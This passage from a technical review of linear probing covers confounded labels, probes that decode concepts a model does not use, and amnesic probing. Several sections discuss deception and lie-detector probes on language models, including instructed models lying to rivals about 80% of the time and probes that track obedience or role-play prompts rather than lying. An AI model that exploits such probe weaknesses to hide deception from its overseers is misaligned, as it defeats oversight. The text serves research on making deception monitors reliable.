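The instructions altered the model's activations, so the refitted scores combine changes in the representation with changes in the probe. A researcher who compared only these scores might think that some instructions had inverted the model's representation of the truth, and could not correct that impression by looking at the model's behaviour. Under two of the instructions, the model lied to rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

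Jayabahu acknowledges limits to these experiments. Because the prompt states the bit, the mixed-fitted probe may have detected a stored copy of the input. In another version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two queues. For a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated bit was decodable by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was not just detecting a copied word, but no model in this version deceived rivals reliably. The mixed-fitted probes also had about twice as much training data as the ally-fitted ones, including labelled rival trials. The results show that a linear probe could recover the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels or whether the model used the bit. Jayabahu cites two reports of deception probes with AUROCs of about 0.37 but does not claim that perfect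 aliasing caused either result.

### Which feature the probe follows

The labels give no reason to prefer one of two coinciding features, but the geometry of the representation does. Suppose that feature A shifts the representation by *u* when present and −*u* when absent, and that feature B shifts it by *v* or −*v*. In training, A and B are always both present or both absent. The two class averages then differ by 2(*u* + *v*), and a simple probe points along *u* + *v*. For a new example with A but not B, its score, measured from the midpoint between the classes, is

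(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = ‖*u*‖² − ‖*v*‖².

The probe predicts label A if *u* is longer and label B if *v* is longer. If *u* has length 3 and *v* has length 2, the score is 3² − 2² = 5, so the probe classifies the example as A. The cross terms cancel, so the result holds even if the two directions overlap.

This fits the feature-strength experiments mentioned earlier, in which probes mostly followed the feature that changed the average activations more. The experiments covered 37 features of text, including its language, whether it contained code and whether it contained lies. In a typical case, a classifier trained to distinguish Spanish code from English prose went on to classify Spanish prose and English code by language. Across 663 pairs of features, a single strength value for each feature correctly predicted which one a probe would follow in 96.5% of the pairs left out when the strengths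 were estimated.

Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a probe for either is especially likely to learn something else that coincides with it. Intensifying the weaker feature, for instance by making every sentence a blatant lie, changed which feature the probe learned in only one of the 663 pairs. An AI system did most of this work without a detailed review of its code, and the human researcher thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong.

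Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, derives the same difference of squared lengths for probes meant to detect whether a model's answer is correct. A model usually endorses its correct answers and rejects its wrong ones, so such a probe may instead detect whether the model endorses its answer. Lu sampled four language models' answers to questions about maths and films, then asked each model whether it believed its answer. The useful cases were correct answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

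Lu built a probe from the difference between the average representations of correct and wrong answers, without using the models' opinions. When Lu applied a probe from one subject to the conflict cases in the other, it tended to rank the wrong but endorsed answers higher. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874 across all eight combinations of model and transfer direction. The training sets included conflict cases, so opinion can dominate a correctness probe even when the two labels do not always agree. Lu used only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the results do not measure how often such conflicts occur in ordinary use.

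### Confounded probes in practice

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. An answer counted as false if it contradicted what the same model said as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, most probes had AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and all the false ones from a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the character's prompt.

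The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. A probe that relied on asking the model whether it had lied fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and another, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, fell from 0.862 to 0.438.

Von Klinski and colleagues suspected that the probes' training data had linked truth with obedience, so they wrote problems in which the correct answer broke a formatting rule. If the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, "(13)" is correct but disobedient, while "[11]" is wrong but obedient. All but one of the earlier probes scored between 0.032 and 0.393, well below chance. The exception scored 0.956, but only 0.196 on the original role-play test, so it probably also tracked obedience, with its output inverted.

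A similar problem affects probes for objects in images. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes without any examples of the concept. They first trained an ordinary probe on activations from the image classifier ResNet50, using, for example, images with and without horses. They then collected horse-free images that this probe misclassified as containing horses, and trained a second probe to distinguish them from other horse-free images. Across 148 concepts, the second probes detected the concept with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was 0.62.

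Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the ordinary probes' accuracy comes from features that merely accompany the concept. The similarity between the probes is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the researchers used the ordinary probe to select the second probe's training images. A probe that responds only to the shape of a horse could misclassify a donkey as a horse, and a second probe trained on donkeys would then learn much the same shape. More direct evidence is that the ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random scenes, though the artificial images may also have been harder to classify for other reasons.

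A correlation that is imperfect in the world can be perfect in a small training set. With only 50 positive and 50 negative training images, every horse may appear with grass. The ResNet50 representation also has far more dimensions than there were training images, and ordinary probes separated those images perfectly for all 148 concepts. A probe can therefore fit the training set without learning the intended concept.

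Perfect aliasing can also undermine attempts to correct for it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether the language model Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction (inference to the best explanation) differently. They took 250 problems of each type from a separate dataset, so the dataset always matched the type of reasoning. Linear probes identified either with 100% accuracy.

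To remove the influence of format, Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each representation from its dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, then subtracted the prediction. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they concluded that the probes had detected only format. That conclusion does not follow, because the dataset label was also the reasoning label. Much like LEACE, subtracting the prediction makes the average representations of the three types of reasoning almost equal, so a linear probe can't tell them apart. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented the three types differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may have removed a genuine signal, and they leave a test without the dataset label to future work.

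Format is still a plausible explanation. Two of the datasets offered four answers and the third offered two, and their vocabulary also differed. The model's written reasoning matched descriptions of the expected type in only 42.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance. But the probing results alone can't distinguish between format and reasoning.

### Training data that separates the labels

Researchers could vary the training data so that the labels sometimes disagree. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement* that nobody can separate two completely correlated concepts without further assumptions, but that a couple of examples in which the concepts do not vary together can be enough in theory.

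Mueller and colleagues generated sentences with known properties and varied the training correlation between positive sentiment and scientific subject matter. They then measured how closely probe scores tracked the true labels on a separate test set. Performance was steady up to a correlation of 0.5 (κ = 0.75 for balanced binary labels) and then declined.

The type of probe also affects how much counterexamples help. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that logistic-regression probes improved with more training images, while probes based on the difference between class averages did not. If 99 of 100 horse images show grass, the one exception barely changes the average, but logistic regression can give such a hard example much more influence. In the feature-strength experiments, the number of counterexamples mattered more than their share of the data. Adding one of the two missing combinations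 was enough for the classifier to handle the other in 69% of pairs, and most of the failures involved lying and similar behaviours.

Von Klinski and colleagues had more success when they trained their own probe partly on questions where the prompt required a false answer, so that answering truthfully meant disobeying. The probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test and 0.976 on the role-play test in which both answers came after the character's prompt. The formatting score is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to break the link between truth and obedience. The role-play score is better evidence that the change made the probe more reliable.

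A probe may still fail to find the intended concept after the labels are separated. Lu used the conflict cases to estimate one direction for correctness and another for the model's opinion. Within the same subject, the correctness direction ranked new conflict cases better than chance in only one of eight tests. This can happen if the correctness direction overlaps with a stronger opinion direction. Probes trained specifically to classify the conflict cases might have done better, but Lu did not test them.

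A direction that works for one task may also fail on another. Jayabahu applied mixed-fitted probes for the stated bit, without refitting them, to a Gemma model that had to infer the bit from two queues. Their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes fitted to that task reached 1.000 by layer 24. Excluding the prescribed answer had therefore not made the original probes general truth detectors.

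The necessary counterexamples may be hard to obtain. For deception, they include cases in which a model lies and someone knows it, which may not exist for a model that nobody has caught. Obedient models cause a related difficulty. Researchers often train deception probes by giving a model equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions and using the instruction as the label. Suppose the model lies at rate *d*_h under honest instructions and *d*_d under deceptive ones. As Jayabahu shows, the instruction label agrees with the label "the model lied" at a rate of

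κ = ½[(1 − *d*_h) + *d*_d].

A model that always obeys has *d*_h = 0 and *d*_d = 1, so κ = 1 and no example distinguishes lying from being told to lie. At κ = 0.99, 2,500 trials yield an average of 25 examples that do.

Researchers can also only separate labels they have thought of. Von Klinski and colleagues built tests for three suspected confounders: obedience, how likely the model was to give the answer, and agreement with the beliefs of the character it was playing. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on asking the model whether it had lied passed all three almost perfectly. But it scored 0.171 on the role-play test in which both answers came after the character's prompt, and the researchers concluded that other confounders probably remained.

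## The difference between a decodable concept and a used one

Even if a probe has found exactly the intended concept, the classifier's output may not depend on it, because later layers may never use a property that a probe can decode. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI systems, treats this as a basic limit of probing.

### Three separate claims

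A high probe score can suggest any of three claims about a representation *z* and a concept label *y*_p:

- The representation carries information about the concept if I(*z*; *y*_p) is greater than zero. Some function of *z*, possibly a very complicated one, then predicts the concept's probability better than a constant does.
- A probe of a given kind can decode the concept if a probe of that kind, such as a linear one, predicts it from *z* better than a constant guess on new examples.
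- The classifier uses the concept if changing the concept's part of *z*, and nothing else, changes the classifier's output.

If a probe can decode a concept from *z*, then *z* contains information about that concept, because the probe is itself a function of *z*. But *z* can also contain information that a linear probe cannot decode, since the function that predicts the concept may not be linear. Use neither implies nor follows from information or decodability.

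How much information a representation carries about a concept, and whether a probe can decode it, depend on the examples. A representation that holds only the task label carries information about negation in balanced data with κ = 0.8, but none in balanced data with κ = 0.5. Whether the network uses the concept depends on its weights, which stay the same whatever data the researcher collects. A contradiction classifier may respond strongly to the word "never" even if the test data contain no negation words and a probe would have nothing to predict.

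A claim that a model uses a concept also has to specify which output the concept affects. Suppose that deleting a negation word lowers a classifier's score *s* from 2.0 to 1.4. Negation then affects the classifier's probability of contradiction, which falls from 88% to 80%, but not its answer, which is still "contradiction".

### A perfectly decodable concept with no effect

Take a representation with one task feature *z*_m and one concept feature *z*_p, each equal to +1 or −1 according to its label. Let the final layer compute

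*s* = 2*z*_m + 0*z*_p.

A probe with weights (0, 1) predicts the concept correctly on every example, at any κ. But *s* stays the same when *z*_p changes from +1 to −1, so the classifier does not use the concept.

The same can happen when the features do not have separate coordinates. If changing the concept moves the representation by δ, a linear final layer with weights *w* changes its score by *w* · δ, which is zero whenever δ is at right angles to *w*. With 768 coordinates and a single score, the directions at right angles to *w* form a 767-dimensional space, so the representation can hold a lot of information that does not affect the score.

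The probe's accuracy does not depend on the angle between δ and *w*. Suppose the concept is balanced, δ has length 4, and the representations otherwise vary randomly around their averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along δ is 97.7% accurate at any angle. But if *w* has length 1, changing the concept moves the score by 4 when δ and *w* point the same way, by 2 when they are 60 degrees apart, and by 0 when they are 90 degrees apart.

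For a representation in an earlier layer, no single *w* determines a concept's effect on the output. The later layers are nonlinear, so the concept may affect the output for some inputs and not for others.

### Two explanations for one score

A probe can accurately predict a concept from a classifier's representation even if the classifier does not use the concept, for two reasons. The representation may have no concept feature, in which case the probe predicts the concept from the correlated task feature. Or the representation may have a concept feature that the classifier gives no weight.

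Suppose two contradiction classifiers both use the score *s* = *z*_m and never make a mistake. The first classifier's representation is *z*_m alone. The second's also contains a negation detector that is right 80% of the time, whatever the task label, but has zero weight in the final layer. On balanced data with κ = 0.8, the best negation probe for each representation is 80% accurate.

| | Task feature only | Task feature and unused detector |
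|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy at κ = 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Best probe accuracy at κ = 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Does changing the concept alter the representation? | No | Yes |
| Does changing the concept alter the output? | No | No |
| Could a retrained final layer use the concept? | No | Yes |

This distinction explains why the earlier experiments on clean classifiers gave different results. The negation probe scored about 50% at κ = 0.5, as it would if the representation held only the task feature. Ravichander and colleagues' tense probe scored 82.8% on balanced data, so their encoders must have held features related to tense.

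### Used but not linearly decodable

A linear probe can also miss a concept that the output depends on. Suppose a layer in the middle of a network has two activations, *u* and *v*, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the concept is present when they are equal. Both activations average zero whether or not the concept is present, so the best logistic-regression probe gives them zero weight and scores 50%. A linear rule that predicts "present" only when both activations are +1 would be right in three of the four cases, but logistic regression does not produce this rule because the rule does not lower the average loss.

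The next layer can still compute the concept with two hidden units, max(0, *u* + *v*) and max(0, −*u* − *v*). Their sum is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. If the network bases its answer on that sum, the output depends entirely on a concept that a logistic-regression probe cannot decode. A small neural network used as a probe could decode it perfectly.

A linear probe is less likely to miss a used concept in the last representation, when the final layer is linear. Suppose the concept is unrelated to everything else in the data, and adding it always moves the score in the same direction. Examples with and without the concept then have different average scores, so the score is itself a linear probe for the concept. If the concept is unrelated to everything else in the data, a linear probe can miss it while the model uses it only if the concept raises the score for some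 examples and lowers it for others.

In one task that Ravichander and colleagues invented, the network receives two strings of letters, each beginning with *a* or *b*, and has to decide whether they begin with the same letter. Changing the first letter of the second string always reverses the correct answer. But if the letters are balanced and the final representation holds only the answer, "same" or "different", then it carries no information about the second string's first letter, and no probe can decode that letter from it.

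### Early evidence from control datasets

The comparison of tense probes was one of 12 that Ravichander and colleagues made. They built three training sets in which one property never varies, which they call control datasets. One had 69,652 pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, another had 102,452 pairs with singular subjects, and the third had 43,178 pairs with singular objects. They trained four sentence encoder designs on each control dataset and on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

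The largest of the 12 differences was 2.6 percentage points, with the probe for the control-trained encoder scoring lower. That encoder's probe scored higher in two comparisons. A property's usefulness during training therefore had little to do with how well a probe could decode it.

The encoders started from GloVe word vectors, which were pretrained on large amounts of text. To test how much these vectors contributed, Ravichander and colleagues repeated the comparison with random starting vectors. The table gives probe accuracies for an encoder that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its activations over the words. Always guessing the same label scores 50% in every case.

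| Property | Ordinary data, GloVe | Control data, GloVe | Ordinary data, random | Control data, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
| Object number | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

Most of the probes' advantage over chance on tense came from the pretrained vectors. With random vectors, the advantage was smaller and again about the same for control and ordinary data.

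The control was imperfect because Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences automatically with a parser. Their labels matched the standard tense labels only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably stayed in the past-tense data. They also compared only probe scores, and did not change the tense of a sentence to check whether the model's answer changed.

The string task removes the problem of imperfect sorting. Ravichander and colleagues generated strings of up to 30 letters, each *a* or *b*, and inserted a *c* at a random position after the first letter in a random half of them. The network's task was to compare the first letters, so the *c* could not help it. The network solved the task perfectly, and a probe could tell whether a string contained a *c* with 90.3% accuracy, compared with 50.2% for a constant guess. The researchers call such information incidentally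 encoded.

They also tried to remove the *c* by adversarial training, but no setting worked. At one setting, the probe used in training fell to 49.4% accuracy, but a new probe scored 94.5%. They point out that failing to remove a property is not evidence that the network needs it.

### What untrained networks already contain

Probes can decode some information from a network before it is trained. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) probed two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, while their weights were still random. On images of objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, a linear probe could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Another dataset contained large letters made up of many copies of a small letter. From the same untrained layer, probes identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the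 time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained the networks to recognise one property while the others varied independently of it. Probes became better at decoding the required property, unless they were already perfect. They became worse at decoding the others but stayed above chance, so training had suppressed the irrelevant features without removing them.

When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, colour was much easier to decode than shape after training. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training, despite its relevance to the task. How decodable a feature is after training is therefore weak evidence of whether the network uses it, unless one also knows how decodable it was in an untrained network of the same design.

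### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether classifiers that relied on the wrong feature had still learned the right one. They trained a network to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds on a version of the Waterbirds dataset in which every bird was on its usual background. Its accuracy fell as low as 38.4% on birds against the unusual background. But when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94% in its worst group, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

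The network recognised birds on grey backgrounds, so it used the bird's appearance, but the background had more influence when both were present. The network had started from weights trained on a large image collection, which may have supplied the bird features.

In a second, more extreme experiment, each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a harder picture in its bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied on the digit so completely that its worst-group accuracy was 0%. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression to the same network's representations, using data in which all four combinations were equally common. The new classifier identified the bottom half with high accuracy if it was another digit or an item of clothing. If it was a car or a truck, the classifier did well only when the two halves had sometimes disagreed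 in the network's training data.

Their method for correcting a classifier, last-layer retraining, follows from this. It keeps the encoder frozen and refits only the final layer on a small dataset with groups of equal size. On standard benchmarks it matched or outperformed much more elaborate methods. Because the encoder doesn't change, the decodable information stays the same, but the classifier now gives much more weight to the feature that had little influence before.

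### Syntax probes and grammatical choices

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, asked whether language models with higher syntax-probe scores also make better grammatical choices. For each of 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters, they trained three kinds of probe to recover a sentence's parse tree, which shows how the words depend on one another. They then tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. A model chooses correctly if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

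Probe scores explained almost none of the differences in BLiMP accuracy between models. For a probe that estimates the distance between words in the syntax tree, the adjusted R² was 0.049, and the relationship was not statistically significant. For a probe that identifies which word each word depends on, the adjusted R² was slightly below zero.

Only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to, showed a significant relationship after correction for multiple tests. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about that result. Their control probe, trained to recover similarities in word meaning with no syntax involved, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

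They also looked within each model at four hard sets of sentence pairs. For each pair, they checked whether the probe had found the link that choosing between the sentences seemed to require, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of the four sets, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40% to 60% of pairs for most models. Two unrelated outcomes would match 50% of the time if either one was right on half the pairs.

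Agarwal and colleagues compared scores without changing any representation, so their study does not test whether the models use the syntax that the probes decode. It is good evidence that a syntax probe's score poorly predicts how well a model handles grammar. But the models might still use parse trees and make their mistakes at a later step. They might also represent syntax differently from the human-designed trees used to train the probes.

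### Matching brackets

To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to intervene, for instance by deleting part of a representation or replacing it with activations from another input. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports interventions of this kind on small transformers trained to continue sequences of nested brackets. Transformers, the usual design for language models, move information between positions using a mechanism called attention.

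In a sequence such as ([{}]), each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Sharma and colleagues could decode three properties that describe this structure: the depth, or number of brackets open at a given point; the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms; and the identity of the most recent open bracket. On the harder versions of the task, a linear probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance in depth.

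They then measured how interventions affected accuracy on closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their partners. Deleting the depth direction made no difference on the harder versions. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4 points.

For distance, they compared deleting the probe's directions with deleting equally many random ones. The representation had 64 dimensions.

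| Dimensions deleted | Loss of accuracy, probe's directions | Loss of accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 48.5 points |
| 16 | 31.6 points | 62.5 points |
| 32 | 45.8 points | 75.1 points |

Up to eight dimensions, the directions that carried distance barely affected the choice of closing bracket. Random directions affected it more, presumably because they overlapped with the information about which of 20 bracket types was open.

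Another experiment complicates this conclusion because it suggests that the model does use the distance probe's directions to find the right bracket. Attention compares a vector called a query at one position with vectors called keys at earlier positions. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's directions from the queries and keys, the share of attention that went to the correct bracket fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions and by 0.89 with 32. Deleting the directions from the final layer's output, which the probes read, probably came too late to disrupt the search. The attention experiment has no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of the drop was specific to distance.

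The accuracy measure covers only closing brackets, so it may also have missed a use of depth. Depth determines whether a sequence can end and whether it has reached the maximum number of open brackets. The transformer could use depth for those predictions without using it to choose the type of a closing bracket.

Results in larger language models are similarly mixed. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear maps recovered a word's category with roughly 0.5 to 0.9 accuracy in four models. The same directions varied much more in how strongly they controlled the models' word predictions, and in Qwen3 14B the accuracy was often reasonable but the control was weak. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes experiments that split activations into many simpler features. Changing features that had a large weight only in the probe altered the probe's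 output but not the model's behaviour, while changing features that mattered to both the probe and the model altered both.

### Counting objects

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found mismatches between decodability and use, in both directions, in a single network. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, which it did perfectly. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and has a vector for each patch, plus one summary vector (the CLS token) that the final layer uses to make its prediction.

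To test whether the network used a concept, they copied activations from one image's run into another's at the same layer. In one test, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. When they copied the square's vector from the first run into the second at the middle layers, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The vector must have contained something about the rest of the first image, and the network used it.

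Linear probes trained to read the total count from object patches did poorly in those layers. They exceeded 90% accuracy only in the final layers, where copying the same vectors no longer affected the answer. Probes on the summary vector passed 90% in the middle layers, but copying that vector changed the answer only in the last layers.

| Vector and layers | Linear probe for the count | Effect of copying on the answer |
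|---|---|---|
| Object patch, middle layers | Weak | Changes it |
| Object patch, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| Summary vector, middle layers | About 90% | None |
| Summary vector, final layers | High | Changes it |

Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still moving information from the object patches into the summary vector in the middle layers. Later layers would overwrite whatever a researcher had copied into that vector. By the final layers this transfer is over, so the count in the object patches has no further effect.

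The experiment is less conclusive about whether a count can be used without being decodable. The probe had to choose among ten counts, but copying object vectors changed a choice between only two. A vector might indicate "more than one object" without giving the exact number. This fits the results for images with three or four objects, where copying moved the answer towards the larger count but often failed to reach the right total. Some of the weak probe scores may also reflect too little data. The dataset had only 1,000 images, with three quarters used for training, so each probe had about 75 examples of each count in a space of 768 dimensions.

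### Right answers inside wrong ones

If a model answers wrongly while a probe recovers the right answer from its activations, the model seems to contain information that it failed to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts that assign a word to a key, as in "KEY1 = [apple]", continue with filler and a competing assignment, and then ask for the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B often chose the wrong word. On those trials, a linear probe on its final layer recovered the right word 74% of the time, compared with 39% when the filler was 512 tokens long.

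Guessing among all 50 or so candidate words would be right 2% of the time. This is a lenient baseline, because a probe could beat it by decoding only which words were in the prompt, without decoding which word belonged to which key.

Karim and colleagues define the available information as I(*V*; *H*), where *V* is the right value and *H* is the model's internal state, and the used information as I(*V*; *Y*), where *Y* is the model's choice. The used information measures how closely the choice tracks the right value, which is a weaker condition than use as defined above. A model could compute the correct choice some other way and have high "used information" even if the feature the probe found had no effect on that choice.

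They also intervened by copying activations from successful runs into failed ones, which showed that late attention layers tended to restore the right answer and late feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, tended to spoil it. This locates the failure in certain layers but does not test the probe's direction. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the assignment every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model could do the task when the relevant text was close by.

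Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used a stricter baseline and more models. Their prompts paired eight names with eight tasks, added 64 random tokens and asked for one name's task. A random guess among the eight tasks is right 12.5% of the time. In the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, probes beat this by an average of 19.6 percentage points on the trials the model got wrong. When they kept the list fixed and changed only the name in the question, the probe's answer tended to change with it, so the probe was not just detecting the most recent task or the presence of a word.

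They then shifted each model's activations away from the answer it had given and towards the one the probe had decoded. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tested, by 16.8 points on average. Random shifts of the same size corrected only 2% to 18% of the errors. Shifting activations in this direction therefore affects the output, but that does not show that the unmodified model relies on it.

A correct probe on a wrong answer also doesn't show that the information was lost before the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability, and a model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always chooses A, and a probe on its internal state can identify the right answer every time the model is wrong.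 But B's score identifies the right answer just as well, so the model's output scores depend on the right answer even though its choice never does.

They tested this by training one decoder on Pythia-1.4B's final internal state and another on the scores it gave to the possible answers. On 193 wrong answers from the fully trained model, the decoder using the internal state was right 14.0% of the time and the one using the scores 18.1%, but their average losses did not differ significantly. The decoders had only about 20 training examples for each answer, so a real difference could have gone undetected. Even so, the result means that comparing a probe with the model's first choice can make the model appear not to use information that its scores still contain.

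### Would a network keep a feature it did not use?

A feature takes up capacity in a representation, and training tends to suppress features that do not help, so one could argue that a decodable feature probably has some use. If it does not affect the output under study, it may affect another output or a later layer that nobody tested.

This is a reasonable suspicion about language models, which make a prediction at every position in a text. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) examines why they learn features that do not help predict the next token. It identifies two reasons, besides direct usefulness, that a model learns a feature. In pre-caching, the model computes a feature at one position because it is used at later positions through attention. In circuit sharing, a feature appears at a position where it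 is useless because the same weights also operate at other positions, where it is useful.

Rofin and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. At any point, some squares of the board have no bearing on which moves are legal next, yet probes could partly decode their state. They repeated the training and estimated how much pre-caching, circuit sharing and direct usefulness had each pushed the model towards its final representation of those squares. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for circuit sharing, in the same arbitrary units. For direct usefulness it was −4.69 to 2.74, which includes zero.

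The argument is therefore partly right about this model, whose seemingly useless features existed because they were useful somewhere. But circuit sharing, in which the weights that compute a feature where it is useful also compute it at other positions, appears to have contributed more than pre-caching. Circuit sharing does not require any layer to use the feature at the position where the probe found it.

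The argument is weaker for a classifier with a single task. The network that compared first letters had only one output, and the random *c* could not improve it. When a network reads a string in order, each letter changes its internal state, and erasing the traces of a harmless letter does not lower the training loss. Keeping the information was the default and had no obvious downside.

Networks may keep less unused information when their representations are small. Ravichander and colleagues varied the size of the representation from 10 to 600 units and found that smaller networks held less information about the concept *c* while solving the task equally well. Decoding a feature from a very small representation is therefore better evidence that the network uses it in some way than decoding it from a representation with hundreds of spare dimensions.

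Even good evidence that a model uses a feature does not show which outputs depend on it. A language model might use the tense of a sentence to choose the next verb, yet give the same answer about whether one sentence contradicts another regardless of tense. Finding out whether tense affects the judgement of contradiction requires testing that output.

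## How use is tested and where the tests fail

Researchers usually test whether a classifier uses a concept by changing something related to the concept and checking whether the output changes. When the task and concept labels are correlated, it is hard to change the concept without also changing task features. Comparing accuracy between groups of examples avoids this difficulty but gives less direct evidence.

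| Test | What the researcher changes | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Deletes directions that predict the concept from the representation | Fall in task accuracy |
| Group comparison | Nothing | Accuracy in the minority groups, relative to a clean classifier |
| Input counterfactual | The concept in the text | Change in the predicted probability |
| Activation swap | Replaces part of one input's representation with the same part of another's | Change in the output |

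### Removal and amnesic probing

If a model uses a property, deleting that property from its representation should make the model worse at its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test. They delete the property by iterative null-space projection (INLP), which has three steps for a concept with two values:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept and scale its weights to length 1. Call the result *ŵ*.
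2. Replace every representation *z* with *z* − (*ŵ* · *z*)*ŵ*. This removes the component along *ŵ*, so the probe now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat, until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

The model's weights stay the same, which matters when studying an existing model. Elazar and colleagues then feed the altered representations to the model's final layer. If accuracy falls, they infer that the model was using the property.

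The experiments tested BERT on predicting the word at a given position. In the main experiment the model could see that word, so it was right about 94% of the time before anything was removed from its 768-dimensional representation.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
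| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes decoded phrase boundaries with high accuracy (a constant guess would get about 59%), but removing that information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt performance.

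Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The result also depended on whether BERT could see the word. When they hid it, as in BERT's original training, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points.

Amnesic probing includes two controls. The first, shown in the last column of the table, deletes equally many random directions. If this does as much damage as deleting the property, the test gives no evidence of use. In the second, the researchers give the model the true value of the deleted property and retrain the layer that predicts words. If accuracy recovers, they conclude that losing the property was enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for five of the six properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably deleted other information as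 well.

Neither control gives much protection against correlated labels. Suppose INLP deletes the task features of a contradiction classifier that never used negation. Deleting random directions would do far less damage, because 20 random directions out of 768 contain on average less than 3% of the squared length of any given direction. The model would also appear to recover when given the true negation label, because at κ = 0.9 with balanced labels, that label alone predicts contradiction with 90% accuracy. Both controls would support the false conclusion that the classifier used negation.

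### What projection does to task features

Theorem 3.2 of Kumar and colleagues explains how INLP can delete task features. It assumes the conditions of their Lemma 3.1, under which a maximum-margin probe for the concept gives some weight to the task features even when the concept features are sufficient. INLP removes whatever direction the probe points in. With one task feature and one concept feature, the first projection changes the task feature from *z*_m to

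*ŵ*_p(*ŵ*_p*z*_m − *ŵ*_m*z*_p),

where *ŵ*_m and *ŵ*_p are the probe's weights on the two features. If the probe used only the concept, *ŵ*_m would be zero and *z*_m would not change. Otherwise the new task feature contains some of the concept.

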